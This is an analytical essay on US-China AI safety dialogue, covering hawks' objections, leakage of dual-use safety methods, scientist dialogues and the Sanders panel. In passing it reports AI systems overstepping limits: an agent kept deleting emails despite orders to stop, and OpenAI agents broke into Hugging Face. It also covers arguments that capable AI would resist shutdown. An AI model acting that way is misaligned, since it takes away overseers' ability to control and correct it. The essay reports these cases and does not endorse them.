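In 2006 Beijing signed an agreement that put the AP1000 reactor, made by the American company Westinghouse, at the centre of its nuclear programme. Critics of talks with China write that entities tied to the Chinese government stole technical and design data from Westinghouse over the next decade, and that by 2020 China had a state-owned competitor. The hacking is well documented, since American prosecutors charged Chinese military officers with it in 2014. But Westinghouse had also agreed to transfer technology as part of the sale, and discussing AI risks doesn't require handing over drawings as a reactor contract does. The precedent is a good reason to be wary of the joint research projects that China reportedly proposed in Geneva, but not of the meeting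 itself.

China voted for UN sanctions on North Korea and says it enforces them. De la Bruyère and Picarsic point out that the G7, the EU and three other countries asked China, without success, to stop helping banned petroleum products reach North Korea. This case is closer to a possible AI agreement, because Beijing would again have to police its own companies and might not do so when enforcement hurt its interests.

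Hawks make two separate claims about the Covid pandemic. The first is that the virus probably came from a Chinese laboratory that had received American money. Its origin remains disputed, and American intelligence agencies have disagreed about it. The second is that Beijing withheld critical information in the earliest weeks. This claim does not depend on where the virus came from. Such withholding is a serious problem for anyone planning a channel for AI incidents, which would be of little use unless officials reported bad news quickly.

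Critics contrast China's pledges at UN climate conferences with its record construction of coal plants. This is the weakest of their four examples. Beijing's main promise was that its emissions would peak before 2030, and building coal plants in 2023 did not break that promise, although the construction is hard to reconcile with Xi's 2021 promise to "strictly control" coal power.

The Los Angeles Times mentions a closer precedent, the 2015 agreement between Obama and Xi that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. Security firms recorded fewer such attacks for a while, and American officials later accused China of resuming them. Like a possible AI agreement, this was a promise between the two governments about conduct that is hard to observe. Hawks count it as a failure, while Geopolitechs mentions it as a loose model for future limits on using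 AI in cyberattacks. Both views are reasonable. A year or two of reduced hacking has some value, but Washington would be unwise to trade chips it could not take back for such a promise.

### How a safety method can leak advantage

Senator Blumenthal expected a dialogue to involve theft, but the methods of theft that McGuire describes don't require one. They include smuggling chips and "distillation", which means training a model on a better model's answers. A White House memo in April 2026 accused Chinese actors of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", though the Los Angeles Times notes that the memo did not accuse Beijing of endorsing this. A company that can query an American model over the internet would learn little more about building one from diplomatic talks.

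A subtler worry is that the Americans might give away useful technology while trying to help make AI safer. Some safety methods are dual-use and can also make AI more capable or more obedient to a censor.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers and choose the better ones. Developers typically train a second model to predict these choices, then adjust the first model so that its answers earn higher predicted ratings. Companies use this to teach chatbots to be polite and to refuse dangerous requests. But the model learns whatever the raters prefer. If the raters' instructions favour freedom and equality, the model learns to favour them too, and RAND points out that developers could instil Communist Party ideology in the same way.

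This example illustrates well why a safety technique isn't politically neutral. It is weaker evidence of what talks would leak, because Western researchers published the method years ago and Chinese companies already use it. The risk of leaks depends on the methods that American companies still keep secret.

RAND gives two other examples. Developers could train a model to help with cyberattacks by using a test of that ability as an exercise. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs. Such designs would be particularly useful to Chinese companies that can't buy enough advanced chips.

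Safer AI may also encourage people to take more risks with it. In the early 1960s the United States shared the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, with the Soviet Union. Washington later refused to share the technology with Pakistan, partly because American officials feared that better control would lead Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness. Chinese commanders might likewise give AI a larger role if American methods made it more reliable.

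RAND acknowledges that Chinese researchers would probably discover most of the same methods themselves before long, but argues that even a lead of a few months could be an important advantage. If McGuire is right that the whole American lead is about eight months, a few months would be a large part of it.

The risk depends on the method, and Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, tried to sort methods accordingly. They asked four questions about each area of work:

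- Could it make the most advanced AI everywhere more dangerous?
- Could it help the rival more than oneself?
- Could it expose other secrets, such as weaknesses in a power grid?
- Could it give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by planting a hidden flaw in shared software?

| Area | What the two sides might do | Main risk with a rival | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Develop ways to check claims, such as how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors learn about hardware; a hidden flaw lets one side fake compliance | Lower |
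| Protocols | Agree on safety procedures or the definition of an AI incident | A government bends the standards to suit itself | Lower |
| Infrastructure | Share computers or testing software | The rival reuses them to build stronger AI, or tampers with them | Higher |
| Evaluations | Test models for dangerous abilities together | Techniques for getting the best out of a model help the rival improve its own | Higher |

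Bucknall and colleagues reached these judgements by argument and historical comparison, without measuring how much any project had leaked. They did not advise rivals to avoid the two harder areas altogether, and they said much depends on the details. For example, a joint test for biased answers would reveal far less than a joint test of hacking ability. Some of them work for the Safe AI Forum, which promotes dialogue between Western and Chinese scientists, so a hawk might expect them to be lenient, but they still considered joint testing one of the harder areas.

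That is awkward for some supporters of talks, because they most often propose testing. Singer, one of Bucknall's co-authors, wanted the two governments to start by discussing how to test models for extreme risks, but would forbid them to share specialised biological knowledge or the prompts they use to make models disclose sensitive data. American experts have suggested similar work in unofficial talks, according to Geopolitechs, and some Chinese counterparts fear that joint testing would let Americans collect intelligence on Chinese companies.

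Verification is more promising, and directly relevant to the hawks' complaint about broken promises. McGuire says that any agreement with China would be impossible to verify, and Center advises American negotiators to have a formula to "test, press and verify". Joint research on verification would address that problem while giving away relatively little. It would still be difficult, because thorough checks might require access to a model's training data, code and internal parameters, which Chinese experts would probably consider a red line, according to Geopolitechs. Checks done only from the outside are more acceptable, but they are also easier to cheat.

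RAND preferred to begin with barely technical subjects, such as risk management and incident reporting. Washington might learn more than Beijing from talks on these subjects, because all three Chinese regulations on AI systems that RAND counted in early 2025 require some form of incident reporting.

### What Washington gains

Former officials who favour talks say the talks also give the United States information. Jeannette Chu handled export controls at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes her saying that dialogue gives Washington "visibility" into where China is going with AI, including its successes and failures. She added that a country that shuts itself out can no longer understand Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them. This is a hawkish argument for talking, and it would confirm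 Chinese experts' suspicions about American motives.

Beijing also hopes to learn from talks. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment told the South China Morning Post (2024) on the day of the Geneva meeting that China joins such discussions to gain insight and influence and to appear a responsible power. It is hard to know which side learns more. American companies have more secrets worth learning, but the officials at these meetings may not know them. Center and McGuire now base part of their case for caution on what they learned at Geneva about Chinese priorities.

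The other reply is that the two governments did reach an agreement. In May 2024 an American official urged China to match Washington's 2022 commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, according to RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024). That November, at a summit in Peru, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan called this "a breaking of the seal that we could actually do something on AI".

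The American summary of the agreement at the time covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so either country could still use AI to analyse warnings of an attack. Some accounts describe the agreement more broadly, as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control altogether.

The agreement is evidence against the prediction that Beijing will cooperate only in return for technology. Washington had already made the commitment it wanted China to match, and it announced no relaxation of chip controls in exchange. It is unclear whether the Geneva talks helped. Before they began, an American official said no major deals were expected and declined to comment on the likelihood of a nuclear pledge there, and the two presidents may have settled the question through other channels.

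McGuire considers the agreement sensible but does not accept it as a model for others. Neither government wants to let a machine decide to launch, so neither gave anything up by promising not to. A serious safety agreement would probably constrain how China develops AI, which Beijing is much less likely to accept. Even among military uses of AI, he thinks nuclear weapons are "likely a class of one", because he can't see Washington or Beijing willingly giving up the advantages of AI anywhere else.

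The oral agreement that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen in November 2026 doesn't necessarily contradict McGuire, because the two militaries could probably keep most of the advantages that he expects them to want. By Bessent's account, the agreement covered all military decisions that use AI, but it required only that humans take part, which is much looser than a promise to do without AI. An officer who approves a list of targets drawn up by an AI system would satisfy that requirement.

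## Objections to meetings between scientists

Critics of meetings between scientists worry more about the Chinese participants than about bad bargains. They question whom the participants answer to, what they are free to say, and whether they can sway American policy.

### How the dialogues work

The best-known series is the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua convened the first in October 2023. Bengio and Yao have won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Zhang is a former president of the internet company Baidu. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, organised the meeting with Russell's centre at Berkeley and the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, according to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023).

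Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who worked on that first meeting, later founded the Safe AI Forum, which now runs the series. The Forum began under FAR.AI and became independent in the second half of 2024, according to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. It takes no money from corporate AI labs, according to the dialogues' website, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists two grants for the dialogues from the American charity, $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. Two Chinese research institutes were partners in the Shanghai meeting.

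Participants usually spend the first day or so discussing technical and policy questions in private. They then agree on a joint statement, sign it as individuals and present it to officials or executives.

| Meeting | What the signatories asked for | Who heard it |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, October 2023 | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance | Released just before the Bletchley summit |
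| Beijing, March 2024 | A ban on AI that copies or improves itself unaided, seeks power, deceives its makers, or enables weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks | Senior Chinese officials and chief executives |
| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency agreements between states, safety guarantees from developers, and research on verification | A group of policymakers |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Compulsory safety evaluations, and "red lines" that an international body would help to verify | Senior Chinese officials and technology executives |

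The signatories have since used the "red lines" first set out in the Beijing list. In Shanghai they went further, declaring that some AI systems already have both the ability and the tendency to undermine their makers' efforts to control them.

Not all the signatories are academics. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, has signed three of the four statements. Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, signed in Beijing ten months before the US Commerce Department put his company on its export blacklist. Sam Bowman of Anthropic and an official from Singapore's media regulator signed in Venice.

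None of the red lines covers government surveillance or censorship. The Venice signatories also wanted developers to prove to "domestic authorities" that their systems would not cross the lines, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. In China that would probably mean the Cyberspace Administration, so a hawk could fairly say that the scientists were entrusting safety to China's censor, although they could hardly choose the country's regulators.

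### The panel in the Capitol

These dialogues attracted little hostility in Washington compared with a public discussion of "the existential threat of AI" that Bernie Sanders held in the Capitol on the evening of 29 April 2026. It lasted about 75 minutes and was broadcast live, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026). His guests were Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT; David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal; and, by video from China, Xue Lan of Tsinghua and Zeng Yi, who runs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. All but Krueger had signed statements from the International Dialogues.

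Sanders said the companies were building "a runaway train with no brakes". He asked whether Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, was exaggerating when he put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent, and nobody thought so. Tegmark put the danger well above 20 per cent, and Krueger above 50 per cent if governments do nothing. Zeng said there was no scientific evidence that superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) could be kept safe, and no practical method for doing so. He recalled that he, Xue and Tegmark had signed a public statement calling for a halt to its development. Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* has the full transcript.

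Krueger said people might lose control of AI because companies want agents that can work for long periods without supervision, but researchers don't know how to give a system exactly the goals they intend. A capable system with slightly wrong goals would have a reason to resist being shut down, because it could not pursue them once it was off. As a small-scale example, he described a researcher at Meta who asked an AI system to tidy an inbox. It began deleting all the emails and continued despite repeated orders to stop.

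Zeng said people would lose control of AI if they handed decisions over to it and could then no longer tell when to intervene, partly because the systems work too fast. He also cited Gödel and Turing to argue that nobody can prove an AI system completely safe. This uses their theorems loosely, since they limit what a general method can prove about every system but do not rule out proofs about a particular one. He was more hopeful than Krueger and thought people who learned to treat weaker species kindly might teach AI to do the same.

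Xue spoke mostly about policy. He called international efforts on AI "fragmented" and blamed this on uncertainty about the risks, the speed of the technology and rivalry between the major powers. He said the idea of an AI race between the United States and China was an "inaccurate narrative", and proposed "safe zones" where their scientists could develop safety standards together. He also wanted the two countries to help poorer ones gain access to AI.

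When Sanders asked how China regulates AI, Xue said it makes rules quickly, updates them often and avoids heavy punishment unless there is clear danger to the public interest. He cited the 2023 measures on generative AI but did not mention their clause on socialist values. He also conceded "weaknesses and problems here and there".

Sanders then asked about AI and children's mental health. Xue replied that China's internet rules kept information safe for children and "also to social safety", and that newer rules aimed to make information accurate and true. "Social safety" is probably a translation of *shehui anquan*, a term Chinese officials use for public order. Xue had included information control in an answer about child protection. Sanders thanked him and turned to Tegmark. A reader objected in a comment under the transcript that nobody had discussed how political elites might use AI to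 make their power permanent.

### What the critics objected to

Many of the attacks came before the panel had spoken, so they targeted the guest list. Scott Bessent accused Sanders of "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI". He added that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard", and compared the event to consulting Hugo Chávez on the economy, according to Domino Theory's *Report Alleges Chinese Influence Behind the AI Data Center Pushback*.

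Bessent made the main **standard-setting** argument. Pat Harrigan, a Republican congressman from North Carolina, made a version of it based on reciprocity, writing on X that Beijing had just blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up, and that Sanders now wanted to give China "a seat at the table". The Washington Post's editorial board called Sanders's idea of cooperation a dangerous "fantasy" and noted that Xue and Zeng had argued for UN guardrails.

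The transcript partly supports this argument. Xue wanted Chinese and American scientists to write standards together, which Bessent opposes. But neither Chinese speaker told the United States how to regulate its companies. Tegmark did, arguing that the government should make AI companies meet safety standards before selling a product, as it does with sandwich shops. Xue mentioned the UN's efforts mainly to complain that existing efforts were fragmented.

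Dave McCormick, a Republican senator from Pennsylvania, called the panel "crazy" given China's record of **espionage** and intellectual property theft, according to Fox. Rick Crawford, who chairs the House Intelligence Committee, told Fox Business that Sanders was a threat to national security. Particle News' *House Intel Chair Calls Sanders a National Security Threat Over AI Panel* reported his remark and noted that there was no public finding of an intelligence breach. Stoll made the most detailed case in *Bernie Sanders Partners With China In Anti-AI Crusade*, writing that Tsinghua had links to cyber-espionage and describing Chinese hacking of Alaskan networks during trade negotiations in 2018.

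Espionage is a weak objection to a public video call, because anybody in Beijing could watch the livestream, and the hacking in Alaska did not depend on a senator's invitation. The objection is stronger against the closed sessions of the International Dialogues. Scientists from both Anthropic and the Shanghai AI Laboratory signed the Venice statement after sessions on early-warning thresholds and verification. A careless remark there could have some value to a rival, though it would reveal much less than the shared tests and tools discussed earlier. None of these critics cited a leak from such a meeting.

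The regime-security argument was the least developed. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told Fox News that he respected Sanders's concerns about AI but thought them overstated, and that Americans should not "partner with foreign adversaries like the Chinese Communist Party" in discussing them. Joe Grogan, a former adviser to Trump, came closer to making the argument when he wrote in Townhall's *Sanders Invites China's AI Czars to Washington* (2026) that the scholars' presence served to "legitimize China's AI playbook". Neither explained how their presence would do this. Xue's answer about children and accurate information would have been their best evidence, because a senator had let a Chinese adviser present content controls as ordinary consumer protection.

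Other critics argued that Beijing was using Sanders to slow American AI. Nathan Leamer, who runs the advocacy group Build American AI, wrote in *America's AI doomers are doing Beijing's work* (Washington Examiner, 2026) that Chinese state media were attacking the energy use of American data centres while Sanders "shared a stage" with two academics affiliated with the Chinese Communist Party. Michael Rosen of the American Enterprise Institute suggested in *The US-China AI war heats up* (Washington Examiner, 2026) that Beijing appeared to be orchestrating a campaign against data centres through Sanders.

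The Bitcoin Policy Institute soon published a report on alleged Chinese influence that discussed the panel and called both scholars "Chinese government affiliates". Its author, Sam Lyman, had been Bessent's adviser and chief speechwriter, as Domino Theory noted. Three senior House Republicans then cited the report in a letter asking the FBI for a briefing by 18 June, according to Gizmodo's *Republicans Claim Anti-Data Center Movement Is a Chinese Psy-Op*. Bessent's post, the report and the letter were therefore not three independent judgements.

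On the day of the panel, Sanders told reporters that if Trump could sit down with Xi, leading American and Chinese scientists could sit down together too, Semafor reported. This is a good reply to anyone who objects to all contact, and Bessent's own involvement in official talks soon afterward strengthened it. It does not address the complaint about influence, because a president meets Xi as a rival with his own interests to defend, whereas Sanders had invited Xue and Zeng as experts whose advice Americans should heed.

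### Whom Xue and Zeng answer to

Xue chairs the national expert committee and heads Tsinghua's institute for the international governance of AI. He is also dean of the university's Schwarzman College, which Stephen Schwarzman, an American financier and Republican donor, helped to fund. The Bitcoin Policy Institute says Xue is also a Counsellor of the State Council, a post that involves advising China's cabinet. Zeng sits on the same expert committee and has served on the UN's advisory body on AI. According to Fox News, he told TIME in 2025 that he was "highly involved in policymaking" through national committees.

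When Sanders introduced the two scholars, he said that both were on the expert committee and that Xue had a fellowship at the Brookings Institution. He did not mention the State Council post.

The word "czars" in Townhall's headline exaggerates Xue and Zeng's power. Xue says the committee drafted general principles before the government wrote laws and regulations, and neither man's position gives him authority over the Cyberspace Administration. But it is also hard to believe that Zeng himself has the "very independent role" he told Sanders scientists need. He and Xue presumably know what happened to Lao Dongyan, the Tsinghua law professor, and both have more official standing to lose than she did.

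The two Chinese scientists who talked with Sanders seem able to speak quite freely about catastrophic risk. Both signed the call to halt superintelligence, which is not Beijing's policy. A hawk can reply that a halt would benefit China because it is in second place. That suspicion is fair, but the two have also endorsed red lines that would bind Chinese companies, and Chinese executives signed the same text in Beijing. But they told Sanders only what an official would have said about content controls. A listener can therefore give their views on loss of control roughly the same weight as any other expert's, and treat their descriptions of Chinese regulation as close to an official account.

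The China AI Safety and Development Association makes the link between scholars and the state more formal. Xue helped set it up and is one of its leading figures. Carnegie researchers found in 2025 that it was a network of existing universities, laboratories and think tanks with government support, rather than a new state agency. Its main job, at least at first, was to represent China in international discussions, whereas Britain's AI Security Institute has staff who test advanced models.

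Critics have reason to suspect that a body like this is doing public relations for China when it meets foreigners. A government link does not disqualify it, since Britain's institute is part of a ministry and the head of Singapore's institute signed two of the dialogues' statements. But a British or Singaporean scientist who contradicts the government risks much less than a Chinese one.

The same connections explain why Western scientists want to meet these people. An independent Chinese dissident could speak more honestly about censorship but could not take a proposal on AI risk to a ministry. Xue told Sanders that "we" had organised Chinese companies to sign updated safety commitments at a Shanghai conference in 2025. Few Western professors could claim the same. The connections that constrain him and Zeng also give them access to Chinese policymaking, so a host who wants that access has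 to accept the constraint.

### Access to models and joint research

Talking to Chinese researchers does not oblige anyone to give them technology. In 2026 Anthropic refused to give a Chinese think tank access to Mythos, a model that had found security flaws in a wide range of software. Hawks can cite this as an example of Chinese institutions using contacts on AI to seek powerful systems. The think tank may also have had a defensive motive, since a country that depends on flawed software would want to find the flaws before an enemy did. The same model can help with attack or defense, so Anthropic had good reason to refuse whatever the motive. The refusal also shows that a company can take part in dialogues, as Bowman did, and still withhold its models.

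In January 2025, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised Washington with a cheap and capable model, Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act. It would prohibit trade in AI technology with China, American investment in Chinese AI, and AI research by Americans in China or with Chinese entities of concern. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and has not become law. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

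Hawley has supported restrictions on AI in fields such as medicine and banking, as Responsible Statecraft noted in its report on the panel. His bill targets research and money, so it probably would not have stopped Sanders from holding a discussion, but it could stop the joint work that follows one, including research on verification.

### What the meetings have changed

The timing weakens the influence argument, because Sanders proposed a moratorium on data centres in December 2025 and introduced a bill in March 2026, a month before the panel. Neither Xue nor Zeng mentions data centres in the transcript. Chinese state media do complain about data centres' electricity use, as Leamer wrote, and may well hope to stir up opposition. But Americans who live near proposed sites have their own reasons to worry about bills, water and noise, so similar complaints in Global Times do not show that Beijing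 persuaded them.

Critics have a stronger case on superintelligence. Zeng told the panel that the world should stop building it. Twelve days later Sanders asked Trump and Xi to make progress on a treaty to ban it and to let scientists draw up "AI redlines", according to Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*. In September he announced legislation for a permanent ban, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported. A critic can accurately say that an American senator adopted a policy that two advisers to the Chinese government had endorsed. However, Tegmark's institute organised the statement against superintelligence that the advisers signed, so the idea reached Sanders at least as directly from the institute as from them. Congress has not passed the ban.

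The panel did not lead to official talks. Sanders said during the panel that he had already read that AI would be on the agenda when Trump met Xi. In September, House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026) announced another appeal for diplomacy, but by then the two governments had agreed to a dialogue. The panel's most visible effect in Washington was the Republican letter to the FBI.

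The effect on China is harder to judge. The organisers say that Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the red lines when the scientists presented them in Beijing in March 2024. Ya-Qin Zhang, one of the conveners, said in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* that many governments, "including China", had used the dialogues' statements as a reference when writing their policies. As a convener he has an interest in making that claim, and he did not name any policy.

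Judging by the dates, the dialogues could have had some influence. TC260 published its first framework on AI safety six months after the Beijing meeting, and the second version came two months after the scientists met officials in Shanghai. But Chinese experts were reading Western work on these dangers anyway, and no binding Chinese rule contains the red lines. Liu Chong of CICIR prefers not to have fixed red lines, so at least one well-placed adviser remains unpersuaded of the dialogues' central idea.

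Zhou Bowen is the most promising lead on whether these meetings had any effect. He attended the Shanghai dialogue in July 2025 as director of the laboratory that co-hosted it, and eight months later he took charge of the standards group that is now considering a compulsory shutdown mechanism for AI agents. He was already interested in safety, so the meeting may not have changed his thinking. If it did, foreign scientists helped make the case for tighter control of Chinese AI, which is the opposite of what the critics feared.

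## The case for talks from shared fear of losing control of AI

The scientists who call for red lines, and most of the officials who favour talks, rely on an argument that does not depend on trusting Beijing. It has three premises:

1. An AI system that escaped human control could harm both the United States and China, whichever of them had built it.
2. Neither country can prevent this by itself.
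3. Two governments can cooperate if they share an interest, even when they share no values.

Anyone who accepts all three has a reason to discuss loss of control with China while competing over nearly everything else. Bill Bishop set out much the same premises in his China newsletter, Sinocism, in the *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*. He wrote that the two countries are "mutually vulnerable" to some AI risks and do not need a common political system to deal with them. He drafted the proposal with OpenAI's Astra model and doubted that politics would allow it. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026), in *Ahead of Beijing*, described making the case in person in Shanghai and Beijing that April. Kelly is a retired FBI agent and Beall is a former Pentagon official. They insisted that common cause on such risks "is not a concession".

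### How well the premises hold

The claim that both countries would suffer is most convincing for extreme cases. A system that could copy itself between computers, and that nobody could shut down, would not stay in the country that built it. The accidents so far have been smaller and have mostly hurt American companies or American allies, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Xiao writes, though, that an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain that incident.

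Many hawks would dispute the claim that neither country can prevent such a disaster alone. They think Washington can regulate American companies itself and use export controls to keep Chinese ones too far behind to build anything dangerous. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, replied that the controls have slowed China but are "only postponing the inevitable", because China has plenty of skilled engineers and will eventually get more computing power. McGuire's own estimate of the American lead, about eight months, supports their argument. If the gap stays the same, a Chinese company will be able to build whatever worries Washington today about eight months from now. A hawk who expects the lead to grow to several years can still reject the claim, at least for that long.

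The Cold War is good evidence that rivals can cooperate without common values. In 1972 the American and Soviet navies agreed on rules to stop their ships and aircraft from colliding, even though both governments expected to remain enemies. An American think-tank writer applied the same reasoning to AI in China Daily in 2025, arguing that the United States and China could share the science of how models behave and fail without having any laws in common.

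A common interest is not enough, though, because each side would prefer the other to make the sacrifices for safety. If an American company delays a dangerous model and its Chinese competitor does not, the American company loses business and the danger remains. Wagman (2026) accepts this in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, and argues that restraint makes sense only if each side is confident that the other is restrained too. She therefore wants shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. So the argument is stronger for talks than for promises, and it supports promises only where somebody can check that they are kept.

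### Why the Party might fear runaway AI

Some supporters turn the hawks' main complaint into a reason for talks. They argue that a party bent on control has a selfish motive to keep AI from escaping because, as noted earlier, an escaped AI could threaten the regime's security.

There is some evidence that people close to the Party think this way. In May 2026 CICIR, the think tank tied to the Ministry of State Security, published an essay on relations with Washington. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises the essay, which warned that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological, information, financial and social security problems. The Party worries about its own position in the fields of "information" and "social" security, so the essay evidently treats runaway AI as a threat to political order as well as to human life.

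Another example is Fang Binxing, who helped design the Great Firewall, China's internet censorship system. He wrote in 2020 that AI systems that came to defend their own "right to survive" could fight humans and bring disaster.

The Chinese Communist Party's fear of losing control of AI is real, but it does not lead only to safety. The Party may be content once it controls the companies, since putting a Party committee in a laboratory is easier than solving the technical problem of keeping a very capable system obedient. Fear for its own standing also gives the Party a reason to hide an accident. Kendra Schaefer, who follows technology policy at the consultancy Trivium China, thinks a major AI incident might persuade Beijing to restrict the open release of models. But she expects it to close itself off, as it did during Covid, rather than share what happened, according to Trivium China's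 *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*.

The argument also leads to advice that many hawks would hate. Brundage and Werner want Washington to reassure Beijing that it does not mean to use AI to destabilise the Party's authority, because Chinese leaders who feel safe at home would have more room for caution. If they think American AI threatens their rule, they might cut corners on safety to catch up. This prediction may be sound, but critics of engagement object to making the Party feel secure. The more a supporter relies on regime security as Beijing's motive, the more directly the two sides disagree about whether to offer that reassurance.

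### What two studies of documents found

Two studies have compared what Americans and Chinese say about these dangers. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, collected public statements by officials, leading scientists and people who advise governments. For China, they first searched for the usual Chinese term for artificial general intelligence, then used the results to find more search terms, such as "existential risk" and "alignment". Durgin, who is fluent in Chinese, translated statements that had no English version.

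They found that experts in both countries worried about AI systems escaping human control and about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself. Scientists at Peking University wrote that the default result of such an explosion would "inevitably be catastrophic". Americans had given Congress similar warnings. The main difference was that the Chinese texts also treated forbidden speech as a security problem. One rule would suspend users who asked for illegal or "unhealthy" content three times in a row, or five times in a day.

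This evidence is limited because Wasil and Durgin searched for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so they were bound to find some, and they say they did not try to be systematic. Their examples also favour scholars. Of the seven Chinese statements on safety and security they quote, four come from scientists, and all four are about catastrophe. The other three come from one document by TC260, the official standards committee. In one, the committee told companies to be careful with models that can deceive people or copy themselves, and the other two deal with forbidden content.

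*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is more systematic. In April 2024 the researchers gathered 44 government and company documents, 30 of them Chinese. They read them line by line in the original languages and sorted 430 passages by the risk or type of rule each concerned. Two of the researchers then separately judged whether the two countries' views on each subject overlapped strongly, moderately or weakly, and settled their disagreements by discussion. The team left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own people, which makes their evidence harder to dismiss as diplomacy.

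Overlap was strong on two risks, unreliable systems and users who are not told enough about the AI they are dealing with. It was weak on privacy and moderate on everything else, including dangerous capabilities, the category closest to catastrophic risk. Within that category the agreement varied a good deal:

| Danger | American documents | Chinese documents |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Frequent, with attention to how much AI adds to what the internet already offers | Some mentions, usually as a type of forbidden content |
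| Cyberattacks | Autonomous attacks, and help to hostile countries | Concern that AI could write malicious software |
| Mass persuasion | A stated worry of leading companies | Little explicit mention, but older rules on algorithms that can mobilise the public |
| Escape from human control | Widely discussed | "Some evidence" of concern |

The table is awkward for supporters of talks, because agreement was weakest on loss of control, the danger their argument is about. Content control also shaped Chinese thinking about weapons. One state-linked institute tested models for information on hazardous chemicals under the heading of content security, alongside gambling and pornography. That kind of test checks whether a model will produce forbidden content, not whether it makes a weapon easier to build. Siddiqui and colleagues note that the drafters of a 2024 version of TC260's standard for generative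 AI mentioned chemical and biological weapons but later removed the reference. The final list of 31 risks includes neither weapons nor loss of control.

Both studies are now old. Siddiqui's team finished their analysis in June 2024, before China published any of its official frameworks on AI safety. Their American evidence relied heavily on a Biden executive order that Trump has since revoked. Several team members also have a stake in dialogue. Siddiqui, for example, works for the Safe AI Forum, which runs the scientists' meetings described earlier. The team still reported the gaps plainly, and concluded that official talks should first cover testing for dangerous capabilities and keeping powerful models away from terrorists and criminals.

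### What Chinese leaders have said

Since then, top Chinese leaders have spoken about the subject. In early 2025 Ding Xuexiang, one of China's seven highest officials, warned against unchecked global competition in AI, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). That July the premier, Li Qiang, opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where China released an action plan with detailed safety proposals. In its *World AI Conference Recap*, Concordia AI judged it unclear how the proposals would be carried out.

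Xi spoke at the same conference in July 2026, for the first time in its nine years, and gave one of the four parts of his speech to safety. He said that AI must stay under human control and called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, according to Xiao. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) quotes an AI safety researcher who joked that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me". But Xi also opposed "overstretching the national security concept" and putting one country's security above that of others, a criticism aimed at American export controls. He wanted both caution about AI and an end to the restrictions on Chinese AI, and he did not say which he would give up for the other.

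At the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, went further than the leaders and urged governments to cooperate on catastrophic risks from AI. Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, said before Trump's visit in May that the two countries should "check brakes before setting off". People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, listed AI safety beside climate change as a challenge facing both countries.

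These statements differ in authority. Xi's words bind officials, at least in principle, and an ambassador speaks on instructions. Fu left government years ago, although she would be unlikely to give such a speech in Munich if Beijing objected. Concordia AI cautions that the Chinese experts' views it collected around the May summit are not official policy, but says they help shape the debate in China. None of the leaders has committed China to limiting the development of any system or explained what keeping AI under human control would require of a Chinese company.

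### Concordia AI's count of safety papers

Research output is harder to fake than a speech. Concordia AI counts Chinese technical papers on frontier safety. Its report *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) found nearly 15 a month over the previous half-year, with 11 research groups writing a large share of them. Its 2026 report is the source of the rise of roughly 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026 that Thorbecke cited. By the middle of 2026 Concordia's database showed 50 to 60 papers a month, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*. That is three or four times the figure from early 2024 and, given the 60 per cent rise, implies that the monthly number in June 2025 was in the thirties.

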